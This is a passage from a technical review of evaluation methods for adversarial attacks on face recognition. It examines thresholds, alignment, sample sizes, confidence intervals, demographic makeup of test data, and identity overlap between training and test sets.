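which contains no threshold. Suppose an altered photograph scores 0.25 as a whole image and 0.35 after alignment. With the thresholds for IRSE50, 0.311 and 0.271, its margin falls from +0.061 to −0.079, a change of −0.140. An unaltered photograph's margin changes by −0.040. The difference is −0.100, or simply 0.25 minus 0.35. A negative shift means that the person is easier to recognise after alignment than the whole-image test suggested.

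A reader who distrusts the new thresholds can therefore still check whether alignment weakens an attack. But they can't use the shift to work out how many people a system would recognise, because that depends on the threshold.

The measure also doesn't protect against other mistakes in preparing images. In the main MI-FGSM experiment, the researchers gave the FaceNet surrogate pixel values on the wrong scale. When they rebuilt the attack with the right scaling, alignment removed 36% of its success instead of 56%, and the paired shift shrank from −0.100 to −0.037. Alignment still weakens the attack, but the headline loss of 30.5 points partly comes from an error much like those the paper criticises.

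Across two attacks and three collections of faces, MobileFace's shift was positive in five cases out of six, while the other three models' shifts were almost all negative. One possible reason is that MobileFace's impostor scores average 0.072 higher on whole images than on aligned faces, compared with at most 0.016 higher for the other models. Adjusting for this removes about half of MobileFace's anomaly for ordinary attacks, but only 15% for attacks built with alignment in mind. The researchers separated these two groups of attacks only after seeing the results.

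### Newer models and commercial systems

The four standard models are old, and the attacks used them as surrogates. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore scored the same FFHQ files on three newer models that were not used to build the attacks. The table gives dodging success on whole images and then on aligned faces.

| Model and training collection | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, WebFace600K | 31.1% → 0.6% | 69.0% → 25.8% |
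| MobileFaceNet, WebFace600K | 58.9% → 5.9% | 91.3% → 73.1% |
| ResNet-100, Glint360K | 32.6% → 0.7% | 66.2% → 20.5% |

MI-FGSM loses 90 to 98% of its success here, and 71 to 93% when built with the right pixel scaling, so the problem is not limited to old models. The researchers also report that SSM-Attack's paired shift is 10.7 times larger here than on the standard models, but this figure exaggerates the contrast because MobileFace's positive shift cancels most of the negative shifts in the average for the older models. Without MobileFace, the factor is about 2.3.

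MI-FGSM also lost 37.7 to 54.7 points on 300 portraits with the detector and alignment from InsightFace, the software library that supplies the newer models, so the researchers' own alignment code isn't responsible either. Four of the surveyed methods crop faces to the detector's box without aligning them. The researchers expected this to give results between those for whole images and aligned faces, but the results were worse. With thresholds measured on aligned faces, the models accepted 2.6 to 8.9% of strangers on boxed faces, compared with 1.3 to 2.7% on whole images.

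Two commercial services also recognised many more of the altered faces than whole-image tests suggested. The researchers sent about 100 altered photographs per attack to Face++, a Chinese service, and to Amazon Rekognition. The laboratory columns show results for IR152.

| Attack | Laboratory, whole image | Laboratory, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13.1% | 8% |
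| SSM-Attack | 100% | 72% | 61.6% | 18% |

Aligned tests came closer to the commercial results in every case, but they still greatly overestimated how well SSM-Attack worked on Rekognition. The services use unknown recognition models, so part of the difference may come from attacks failing to transfer to a new model rather than from image preparation.

The thresholds are uncertain as well. On Face++, five of 300 ordinary impostor pairs passed at the threshold documented to allow one in a thousand, so the researchers set their own threshold to allow 1%. On Rekognition, none of the 300 pairs scored above 10 out of 100, so the researchers could not identify a 1% threshold, and the table uses Amazon's documented value of 80. SSM-Attack's success rate there ranges from 7% to 32%, depending on where the threshold is set between 10 and 90.

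### Different detectors and ways of resizing

A year earlier, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) found large effects from a different part of image preparation. It tested three dodging attacks on 3,000 CelebA-HQ pictures of 300 people. The same ArcFace model was used to build and test the attacks, and only the face detector (seven options) or the resizing method (four options) varied.

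Nearly every attack succeeded when the attack and the system used the same detector, but the success rate fell to as little as 22% when the detectors differed. The size of the drop depended on how similarly the detectors crop. Switching among MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace, whose boxes largely overlap, left the success rate at 98 to 100%. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination, at an FMR of 5%. At a stricter FMR, the drop would probably be smaller.

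Their results also show that a success rate can change little even when similarity scores change a lot. With LowKey built for MTCNN, switching the system to the Dlib detector raised the average similarity between altered and original photographs from −0.58 to 0.56, but success fell only from 100% to 96%.

Croft and colleagues found that the resizing method made little difference, but they changed only how the software blends neighbouring pixels, not which part of the picture it samples or at what scale. Their result therefore does not necessarily contradict the large resampling effect that Parlayıcı and colleagues found.

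They also did not study alignment and used pictures that were already aligned. Alignment removes much of the variation between detectors because it moves the landmarks to the same fixed positions whichever detector found them. In the later study's main test, MI-FGSM succeeded 24.4% of the time on aligned faces with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace. However, that study did not test the detectors whose boxes differ most, so the comparison covers only the easier case.

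Even with the same detector and recognition model, an attack's changes to a picture can affect how the face is cropped. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the altered pictures, the box around the face had moved slightly. This weakened LowKey, raising the average similarity to the original from −0.58 to −0.30. In the later study, a similar movement made dodging easier. The results probably differ because of where each attack calculates its changes. Moving the crop weakens an attack designed for one exact crop, but the poor alignment can help one designed for the whole photograph.

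## How many people and images a test needs

Even with the correct threshold and image preparation, a success rate is an estimate from a sample. If an attack succeeds against 500 of 1,000 faces, it might succeed against 480 or 530 of another 1,000. The margin of error depends much more on how many different people are in the sample than on how many comparisons researchers can make between them.

### Three sources of random error

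Some people are easier to impersonate than others, so the result depends on who is in the sample. It also depends on which photographs the test uses, since an attack may work on a dim picture of someone and fail on a sharp one. Many attacks also start from random numbers, so a second run on the same photographs produces different images and a different success rate.

Extra data helps only if it adds more of whatever varies. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time, and the outcomes for two photographs of the same person have a correlation of 0.2. With P people and m photographs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

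0.05/P + 0.20/(P × m)

The first term comes from the choice of people, and extra photographs do nothing to reduce it.

| People | Photographs of each | Total photographs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±5.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

An impersonation test uses a sample of victims as well as a sample of attackers. Hu and colleagues used four victims. If success rates varied between victims with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over four victims would have a margin of error of about ±32 points, however many attackers the researchers tried.

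The randomness of the attack averages out if every photograph gets its own random start, but not if one run produces a few images for use against everyone, as with master faces. Testing five master faces on thousands of people measures those five precisely, but another run might produce better or worse ones. In one experiment, Paik and colleagues therefore ran the random part of their master-face attack 30 times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

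Random error becomes bias when researchers try several versions of an attack and report the best. Suppose ten versions each have a true success rate of one in 1,000, and researchers test each on a different set of 1,000 faces. Each version succeeds once on average, but there is a 57% chance that the best one succeeds at least three times, making its apparent rate at least three times the true rate. Choosing the version on one set of faces and reporting its results on another removes this bias. If an attacker would try several images on a surrogate model and keep the best, that selection is part of the attack, and the test should include it.

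### From a count to a range

For k successes in n independent trials, with p = k/n, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 trials and 4.4 with 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

This formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near zero. If an attack fails against all 58 people in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the attack can never work. An attack with a true success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. The rule of three therefore uses 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the success rate when no attack succeeds. That limit is about 5% for a test of 58 people and about 0.18% for a test of 1,711.

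The Wilson interval works for both low and moderate rates:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

With two successes in 100 trials, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.7% to 4.7%, while Wilson's gives 0.5% to 7.0%. According to *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023), a 95% Wilson interval is similar to the usual one calculated after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

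Low rates matter most when setting thresholds. The standard LFW test has 3,000 impostor pairs, which is too few to establish a strict threshold. About three of them should match at a false match rate of 0.1%, and an average of 0.3 at 0.01%. If a researcher aims for 0.1% by placing the threshold at the third-highest impostor score, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.29%. Placing it just above the highest score shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

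LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs are also of little use for checking a strict threshold. Paik and colleagues set their thresholds on another collection and then tested them on the LFW pairs. At the threshold for a 0.01% false accept rate, four of the five recognition models accepted one impostor pair and the fifth accepted none. They describe the results at strict thresholds as almost the same as expected, but one pair in 3,000 is 0.033%, more than three times the intended rate. With so few pairs, a model whose true rate was several times too high could easily have produced the same result.

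A stricter guideline, the rule of 30, requires at least 30 errors. A count of 30 has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so its 90% confidence interval is roughly ±30%. Measuring an FMR of 0.01% to this precision requires 300,000 independent impostor comparisons, and 0.001% requires three million. Under the rule of three, showing only that the rate is below those levels requires 30,000 and 300,000 comparisons, respectively, with no false matches. Both rules are standard guidance in biometric testing and appear in ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard on measuring biometric performance.

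*Comparison of Confidence Intervals for Large Operational Biometric Data* (Cheng, Micheals and Lu, 2010), a NIST report on fingerprints, concluded that the rule of 30 was not relevant to its tests. At an FMR of 0.01%, 120,000 impostor comparisons gave only 12 false matches. The binomial formula put the true rate between 0.0043% and 0.0157%, and a resampling method gave nearly the same range. This agreement suggests that the interval is correct, but the interval is still wide, with an upper end more than three times the lower end.

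Their test also compared 120,000 people one to one with 120,000 others, so nobody appeared in two impostor comparisons, an advantage few face tests share.

### Pairs that share a person

Most researchers get their impostor pairs by comparing every face with every other, as Parlayıcı and colleagues did with 500 portraits, which gave 124,750 pairs. If one of the 500 people has an unusually common kind of face, many of that person's pairs will score highly. Replacing that one person could remove dozens of false matches, so the pairs carry much less information than 124,750 independent pairs would.

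The loss can be calculated. Let G be the number of people, with one image each, and r the correlation between the outcomes of two comparisons that share a person. Each pair shares a person with 2(G − 2) others, so the G(G − 1)/2 pairs are worth only as much as

[G(G − 1)/2] / [1 + 2(G − 2)r]

independent ones. If r is just 0.01, the 124,750 pairs are worth about 11,400, and the margin on an FMR of 1% grows from ±0.06 to ±0.18 points. Doubling the number of portraits would quadruple the number of pairs but only double what they are worth. In the worst case, r is 0.5 and the 500 portraits are worth 250 independent pairs, the number that can be formed without using anyone twice.

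Small tests have the same problem. Comparing 59 people with one another gives 1,711 pairs, but these are not independent because each person appears in 58 of them. If none match, the rule of three would put the FMR below 0.18% for 1,711 independent trials. At most 29 pairs can be chosen without using anyone twice, and 29 independent trials without a match would leave an FMR of up to 10% possible. The correct limit lies between these two, depending on how much people differ.

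Resampling is a common way to handle such dependence. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the original one, with replacement, recalculates the error rate and repeats this many times to measure how much the rate varies. Drawing individual comparisons would treat them as independent. *Error analysis of pattern recognition systems* (Bolle, Ratha and Pankanti, 2004) introduced the subsets bootstrap, which keeps related comparisons together. In face recognition, researchers draw people instead of pairs and include all the comparisons for each person drawn.

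Fogliato and colleagues tested this method and five others on artificial data for 50 people with five images each. Because they knew the true error rates, they could measure each method's coverage, which is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate. The table summarises their results for two false match rates.

| Method | How it works | FMR 1% | FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Wilson | Treats all pairs as independent | Too narrow | Too narrow |
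| Subsets bootstrap | Draws people, with all their comparisons | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Two-level bootstrap | Does the same, then redraws the comparisons | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Vertex bootstrap | Draws people, with only the comparisons among those drawn | About right | Too wide |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Randomly gives each person a weight of zero or two | About right | Too wide |
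| Adjusted Wilson | Uses the number of independent pairs the data are worth | About right | About right |

The researchers recommend the adjusted Wilson interval, with the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps as good alternatives when the error rate is large for the size of the sample. They strongly advise against the plain Wilson, subsets and two-level intervals. In one of their examples, all three would have led a reader to conclude that one recognition model was worse than another when both had a true FMR of 10%.

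Adding people makes the plain Wilson interval less reliable. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so the interval shrinks much faster than the real uncertainty.

The subsets bootstrap fails because an impostor comparison involves two people, and the method varies only one of them at a time. Fogliato and colleagues' variance formulas imply that, in large samples, the method captures only a quarter of the variance that arises because the same people appear in several comparisons. Where that variance dominates, the intervals are half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 67% of the time.

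The adjusted Wilson interval can also be inaccurate. Fogliato and colleagues repeated the test with samples of 50 people from MORPH, a collection of police mugshots. At an FMR of 0.01%, the Wilson interval's coverage was inaccurate, though better than that of the two recommended bootstrap intervals, which were much too narrow. At a false non-match rate of 1%, all the intervals were too narrow. One possible reason is that mugshots taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, so even photographs of different people may not be independent.

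These intervals apply to a fixed threshold. In an attack test, the threshold is usually estimated from a sample, and the sampling error carries over to the success rate. Fogliato and colleagues handle the same problem for false non-matches by calculating an interval for the FMR and finding the thresholds that correspond to its two ends. They then calculate an interval for the false non-match rate at each threshold and combine the two. Researchers could do the same for attack success.

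### Resampling photographs of the same people

Conti and Clémençon (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Similarity Scoring*, study a different bootstrap, which keeps the people fixed and redraws each person's photographs to measure the error that comes from the choice of images. They split MORPH into two halves containing different photographs of the same people. On one half, an ArcFace network had a lower false non-match rate than a CosFace network at every FMR shown, but on the other half the choice of images alone reversed the order.

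Applied naively, this bootstrap underestimates the false non-match rate. False match and false non-match rates are U-statistics, which are averages over pairs of different observations. When the bootstrap draws photographs with replacement, it can draw the same one twice, and the two copies then form a genuine pair with a perfect similarity score. No such pair exists in the original data. For a person with four photographs, a quarter of resampled pairs are expected to be copies of the same photograph, so the person's false non-match rate comes out a quarter too low on average. With two photographs, it comes out half too low. The false match rate doesn't have this bias because photographs of two different people are never copies of each other.

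On MORPH, which has about four images per person, the naive confidence band mostly did not even contain the error rates that Conti and Clémençon had measured. They correct the band by recentring it. They calculate the false non-match rate that would result if each photograph were also compared with itself, measure how far each bootstrap result falls from that value, and apply those deviations to the measured rate. On 200 artificial datasets, the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

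Researchers analysing an attack test need to resample whatever the conclusion should generalise to. If the conclusion is about people in general, they need to resample people and keep each person's attempts together. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) does this for genuine comparisons. The same approach suits dodging tests, because each attempt involves only one person. In impersonation tests that reuse both attackers and victims, researchers need to resample both.

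### Comparing two attacks on the same faces

Suppose attack A succeeds on 520 of 1,000 faces and attack B on 490. If the researchers tested each attack on different faces, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of ±4.4 points and could easily be due to chance. If they used the same faces for both, the margin of error depends on how many faces only one of the attacks succeeded on.

McNemar's test ignores the faces on which both attacks succeeded or both failed. Let b be the number of faces on which only A succeeded, and c the number on which only B did. If the attacks are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

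(b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Two invented cases give opposite conclusions from the same success rates:

| | Only A succeeded | Only B succeeded | Test value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mostly agree | 40 | 10 | 18.0 | 3.0 ± 1.4 points |
| Attacks often disagree | 230 | 200 | 2.1 | 3.0 ± 4.1 points |

In the first case, chance alone would produce a test value this large about once in 50,000 tests. In the second, chance could easily produce the difference. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only 52% and 49%, so researchers should also publish b and c or the result for each image.

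The test assumes that the faces are independent. Testing 1,000 faces on four recognition models gives 4,000 outcomes, but the four outcomes for each face are related, so adding up the disagreements over all four models would overstate the evidence. Researchers can instead use a bootstrap that resamples the faces and keeps all the outcomes for each face together. The test also compares only the particular runs of the two attacks, so attacks that use randomness need several runs each.

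### Sample sizes in published tests

Published attack tests typically use a few hundred to a few thousand faces. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested query-based attacks on 500 pairs from LFW and 500 from CPLFW, a version of LFW with more varied poses. Samples are this small partly because the attacks need so many queries. Each image could use up to 10,000, so one attack on 500 pairs might need five million.

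The table gives the 95% margin that each sample would allow for a success rate of 50% if its images were independent.

| Test | Sample | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues | 500 pairs per collection | ±4.4 points |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues, main test | 1,000 portraits | ±3.1 points |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues, commercial services | About 100 pictures per attack | ±9.8 points |
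| Croft and colleagues | 3,000 pictures of 300 people | ±1.8 points |
| Paik and colleagues, CASIA-WebFace | 10,572 people, one picture each | ±1.0 point |

The margin of error for Croft and colleagues is too small because they used about ten pictures of each person. If outcomes for the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would be ±3.0 points, about the same as for a test with one picture each of 1,000 people.

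Samples of this size are large enough to distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 60%. They are often too small to confirm a difference of 2 or 3 points between two attacks, unless the researchers compare the attacks face by face. They are also of little use for measuring rates far below 1%, which can matter for attacks at strict thresholds.

### A 9.5-fold gain from about six faces

The match rate for master faces was 9.5 times the rate for random faces (0.076% against 0.008%), the largest gain that Paik and colleagues report. The earlier estimate of the risk at a shared door used these rates, which come from five attempts against an ElasticFace network on LFW at an FMR of 0.001%.

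The attack test used only the photographs in LFW's standard verification pairs, without duplicates. The paper does not give their number, though its appendix lists the full collection of 13,233 images. In a related experiment on the same faces, the low match rates are multiples of about 0.013%, which corresponds to one photograph in roughly 7,700. A rate of 0.076% would then be about six photographs. It is not an exact multiple, so it may be an average over several runs.

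For six matches among 7,700 photographs, the Wilson interval runs from 0.036% to 0.17%. If the chance rate were exactly 0.008%, the gain would lie between about 4-fold and 21-fold. Because the chance rate is given to only one significant digit, rounding alone allows a gain anywhere from 8.9-fold to 10.1-fold. The six photographs may also show fewer than six people. If they showed three people twice each, and the other photographs also came in pairs, the interval would widen to 0.03%–0.23%.

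The attack still did better than chance. Random faces would have matched 0.6 photographs on average, and the probability of six or more matches would be about one in 20,000 if the photographs were independent. The paper's main claim does not depend on this result. The researchers tested four recognition models on two collections, with three thresholds and three different numbers of attempts, and the master faces did better than random faces in all 72 combinations.

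The size of the gain is much less certain, and 9.5-fold is probably too high. It is the largest of the 72 results, and the researchers had chosen the attack's settings because they gave the best match rates. On CASIA-WebFace, the same attack gained only 4-fold at the same threshold, with about four matches among 10,572 faces. A test would need about 62,000 independent faces in each collection to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.076% from one half as high. Another sign of noise is that the researchers' set of ten master faces matched only 0.049% of the LFW photographs, about four, although ten attempts should match more photographs than five attempts.

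The same test is much more precise at looser thresholds. The fourfold gain with 30 attempts at an FMR of 0.1% is based on more than 900 matched photographs. If the photographs were independent and the measured chance rate were exact, the gain would be between 3.7-fold and 4.2-fold.

Ratios of small rates are generally unstable. Schuckers and colleagues simulated 400 people with ten attempts each and a false non-match rate of 2.5%. They divided the people at random into six groups and used a bootstrap to estimate how much each group's error rate might vary, recording the largest factor by which any group's rate changed. The 95th percentile of this factor averaged 290, because some resampled groups had few or no errors. With 800 people, it was 3.5. When successes are rare, the number of matches is therefore more informative than the ratio alone.

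### When a small sample is enough

Researchers may reasonably object that large effects don't need large samples. If an attack impersonates 18 of 20 people at an FMR of 0.01%, chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95% Wilson interval for the attack's success rate runs from 70% to 97%, and a vendor would have to fix the system at either rate. Even one success would be unusual, since strangers' faces would produce at least one false match in 20 attempts only 0.2% of the time.

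About 100 pictures per attack were enough for Parlayıcı and colleagues to show that MI-FGSM does much worse on Face++ than in whole-image laboratory tests. But that many pictures give only weak evidence about which attack is better on Amazon Rekognition, where the success rates of MI-FGSM and SSM-Attack differed by 10 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 points if the two samples are treated as independent.

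The threshold checks on the two services show the same contrast. On Face++, five false matches among 300 pairs give a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 3.8%, which is above the documented 0.1%, so the documented rate was too low for these faces. On Rekognition, no pair scored above 10, but by the rule of three the FMR at that score could still be as high as 1%. That bound is far too loose for setting a strict threshold.

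A small sample is especially weak evidence that a system is safe from an attack. If an attack fails against all 20 people in a test, it could still work on up to 14% of the population (at 95% confidence). A small sample also can't show whether the attack works much better on one group than another. A group that makes up 5% of the population has one member on average in a sample of 20, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

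## Who is in the test data and whether the attack saw it

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for a test set whose mix of people differs from the system's users. Suppose an attack succeeds against 20% of white people and 40% of everyone else. Its success rate would be 26% on a test set that is 70% white, but 34% at a bank whose customers are 30% white. Increasing the test set from 1,000 to 100,000 people with the same mix would reduce the margin of error from about ±2.7 points to ±0.3, but the estimate would stay at 26%.

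Researchers who know the success rate for each group can reweight the results to match the bank's customers. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the researchers have recorded, and it assumes that white people in the collection resemble the bank's white customers in every other way that matters. Press photographs of celebrities differ from login pictures in lighting, make-up and age, and reweighting by race does not correct for those differences.

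### Held-out people, datasets and populations

An attack built from a set of faces may work partly because it fits those particular faces. The least strict safeguard is to test it on held-out people, who come from the same collection but whose faces were not used to build it. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) built sets of nine master faces from 6,223 people and tested them on 1,559 held-out people. Against one ElasticFace network, a set matched 13.24% of the people used to build it and 6.22% of the held-out people.

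People held out from a collection were still chosen in the same way as the rest, and their photos share its style. A test on a held-out dataset, also called a cross-dataset test, changes both. An attack that still works doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one collection, but a failure can be hard to explain because many things changed at once. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports an obvious drop in success on LFW in tests against a commercial system and leaves the explanation to future work. Two celebrity collections may also contain the same people, so a cross-dataset test needs a check that nobody appears in both.

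A test on a held-out population is even stricter. The people in it differ from the original group in who they are and why they were photographed, for example travellers at a border instead of celebrities. This test comes closest to answering an operator's question, but the result applies only to the population tested. Governments hold most of the suitable data. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, none of them scraped from the internet.

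All three tests should cover everything that went into the attack. Friedlander and colleagues generated their faces with StyleGAN, a network trained on FFHQ portraits. FFHQ would therefore not be a fully held-out test set for such an attack, even if the researchers had never used those portraits to choose a master face.

### What the common collections contain

The 1,680 people with more than one picture in LFW account for 9,164 of its 13,233 images, so a success rate calculated over images mostly describes the 29% of people whom the press photographed repeatedly. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) reports that LFW is 69.9% Caucasian, 14.0% African, 13.2% Asian and 2.9% Indian, using the paper's own categories.

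Wang and colleagues created Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) to represent those four groups in equal numbers. The table compares RFW with LFW and three other collections.

| Collection | People | Images per person | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 5,749 | 2.3 | People in the news, mostly white men, with very few children |
| RFW | About 11,400 | About 3.5 | Celebrities, in four equal racial groups |
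| Adience | Over 2,000 | About 12 | Many young faces, in pictures of very mixed quality |
| ColorFERET | Over 1,000 | About 12 | People photographed under controlled conditions, from front to profile |
| IJB-C | 3,531 | At least 9.5 | Public figures |

*Asymmetric Rejection Loss for Fairer Face Recognition* (2020) points out that RFW is balanced by race but not by sex. RFW's race labels are also imperfect. Its creators took the Asian and Indian labels from celebrities' recorded nationality and used the Face++ service to estimate who was Caucasian or African, checking some uncertain cases by hand. *RFW dataset*, a bug report from the Swiss research institute Idiap, describes 44 people labelled Caucasian in the training part of Idiap's copy and Indian in the test part, and more than 6,000 pairs across the two parts that probably show the same person. Other versions may not have these faults.

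Some newer test sets avoid web-scraped celebrities. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?*, built two sets, Hadrian and Eclipse, from MORPH, the mugshot collection. Hadrian tests changes in facial hair and Eclipse tests very dark or bright exposure. Because Hadrian doesn't use celebrities, it is a better test of unfamiliar faces than LFW. However, it has no women; its 6,000 pairs are split evenly between African-American and Caucasian men.

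Dai and colleagues built a much larger set of 150,000 people by taking the WebFace42M training collection and removing everyone who seemed to appear in another collection, MS1MV3. This set suits models trained on MS1MV3 but not those trained on WebFace42M. Their results also depended heavily on which photographs they used. At an FMR of one in a million, the same network rejected 18.52% of genuine pairs when they used four random pictures of each person, and 0.85% with the first four, which tend to be more alike.

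### One threshold, different risks

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison of algorithms, sets a single threshold for each algorithm that gives an overall false match rate of 0.003%. It then calculates a separate false match rate for each combination of sex, age group and region of birth, using two sexes, five age groups and five regions. False matches can differ between groups even when every photograph is good, for instance because the training data contained few people from one group. Missed matches depend more on photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. Group differences in impersonation therefore come largely from the recognition model, while differences in dodging may come from the photography.

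The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) cites one algorithm from NIST's 2019 report with an FMR of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. These are 2.5 and 10 times the rate for white men, which must therefore have been 0.01%. The association, which represents the industry, also notes that rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but that outside Somalia nearly all comparisons between countries stayed below 1%. A rate of 1% is still 100 times what an operator would expect after choosing a threshold to admit one stranger in 10,000.

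A tenfold difference in false matches doesn't mean a tenfold difference in attack success. Suppose that impostor scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that an attack raises every score by a fixed amount. With the three false match rates above, a weak attack that adds one standard deviation and a strong one that adds three would succeed at these rates:

| Victims | By chance | Weak attack | Strong attack |
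|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.01% | 0.33% | 24% |
| Black men | 0.025% | 0.66% | 32% |
| Black women | 0.1% | 1.8% | 46% |

As the attack gets stronger, the ratio of its success rate for Black women to that for white men falls from ten to two, but the gap grows from 0.09 to 22 percentage points. On a sample of 90% white men and 10% Black women, the strong attack would succeed 26% of the time overall, which would hide the 46% success rate for Black women. Real score distributions are not exactly normal, especially at the extremes, so the table illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast actual rates.

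Few measured attack results are broken down by demographic group. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes attempts to make pictures of ten celebrities pass for one another. The paper reports a success rate of 62% among white celebrities and among South Asian ones, but at most 29% in any pairing that involved a Black celebrity. No racial group had more than three members, so the differences may reflect the particular people chosen.

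A system can also adjust its scores by group. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) rescaled scores using typical impostor scores from the same group. It measured unfairness by how far the worst group's two error rates exceed the average across groups, with 1 meaning equality. For one network, rescaling by ethnicity reduced the measure from 4.01 to 1.36 without rejecting more genuine users. If a system makes this adjustment, an attack test that omits it would get the risks for each group wrong.

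### Random strangers and lookalikes

The choice of impostors affects the threshold too. A thief who picks up a lost phone is a random stranger, but someone borrowing a passport will probably choose one from a person of the same sex and similar age. NIST's 2019 tests on mugshots compared impostors only with people of the same sex and race, and its current tests also match them by age.

A rough calculation shows the effect of using random pairs instead. By Wang and colleagues' figures, two people drawn at random from LFW have the same racial label 53% of the time, compared with 25% in a collection with four equal groups. If false matches occurred only within a group, at a rate of 0.1%, the FMR over random pairs would be 0.053% on LFW and 0.025% on the balanced collection. The same threshold would seem about twice as strict on the balanced collection, although the risk from a matched impostor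 would be identical.

Choosing lookalikes changes the results even more. RFW's standard impostor pairs are the most similar ones a recognition model found, and they usually share sex and ethnicity. Linghu and colleagues replaced them with random pairs of the same sex and ethnicity. At an FMR of 0.1%, one network then accepted 89.7% of genuine pairs instead of 63.0%, because the less similar impostors allowed a lower threshold. A lower threshold is also easier for an attacker to reach, so attack success rates on RFW mean little unless researchers state which impostor pairs they used to set the threshold.

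*MixFairFace* (2022) argues that RFW's standard pairs also greatly understate differences between groups, partly because no pair combines faces of different races. LFW-style accuracy scores can hide these differences too, because they use the best threshold for each group, whereas a deployed system usually applies one threshold to everyone.

### Models trained on the people in the test

Researchers train many recognition models on web pictures of celebrities and test them on others. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) checked how many people appear in both LFW and MS1MV2, a training collection of 5.8 million images. For each LFW test image, software picked the two most similar training images, and annotators judged whether either showed the same person. The researchers found 2,009 people in both sets, or 46.93% of those in LFW's standard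 pairs. In its work on Hadrian and Eclipse, the same group found that MS1MV2 also contained 99.8% of the people in CFP-FP and everyone in AgeDB-30, two other common test sets.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained six kinds of model twice, once with the overlapping people in the training set and once with an equal number of other people in their place. The paper reports that overlap raised accuracy by 0.04 points on LFW and by 0.95 on TALFW, a version of LFW with adversarially altered pictures. However, its row of averages appears to repeat the results for one method, CosFace. Averaged across all six, the difference is almost zero on LFW (0.003 points), 0.63 points on a version of LFW with face masks added, and about 1.0 on TALFW.

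Wu and colleagues conclude that overlap matters much more on harder tests, but the relative effect is fairly steady. Leaving out the familiar people increased the number of errors by about 2 to 6% on all five versions of LFW. On TALFW, the version most relevant to security, the models made errors on 35.6% of pairs with overlap and 36.6% without it, so overlap made them look slightly more robust than they were.

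Dai and colleagues found a much larger effect at strict thresholds. They tested a network trained on WebFace42M using people from MS1MV3, 88.6% of whom also seemed to be in WebFace42M. They then removed this apparent overlap from the test and set new thresholds for the remaining people.

| FMR | Genuine pairs rejected, everyone | Genuine pairs rejected, unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 1.65% |
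| 0.001% | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 0.0001% | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Random subsets of the same size gave almost the same results as the full set, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the change. Training pushes the most similar pairs of familiar people apart, which lowers the threshold needed for a given false match rate (FMR). At an FMR of one in a million, the threshold was 0.339 for everyone and 0.527 for unfamiliar people.

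The lower threshold is the bigger concern for security. When the researchers applied it to people outside the training data, the network rejected 4.72% of genuine pairs, close to the 4.49% it rejects at the threshold that admits one in 100,000 strangers from that group. A threshold meant to admit one stranger in a million would therefore admit nearly ten in a million from that group. An attack test that used it would start with a rate of chance matches almost ten times too high.

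Part of this shift could come from labelling errors. If one person appears under two names, their pictures count as an impostor pair with a very high score. Dai and colleagues linked 603 such pairs among the unfamiliar people, using a similarity cut-off of 0.70. Duplicates below that level would remain, and perhaps a hundred would be enough to raise the strictest threshold considerably. The unfamiliar people may also have worse photographs. Wu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of the effect of overlap, because it changes the training data and keeps the same test faces, but it doesn't measure errors at strict thresholds.

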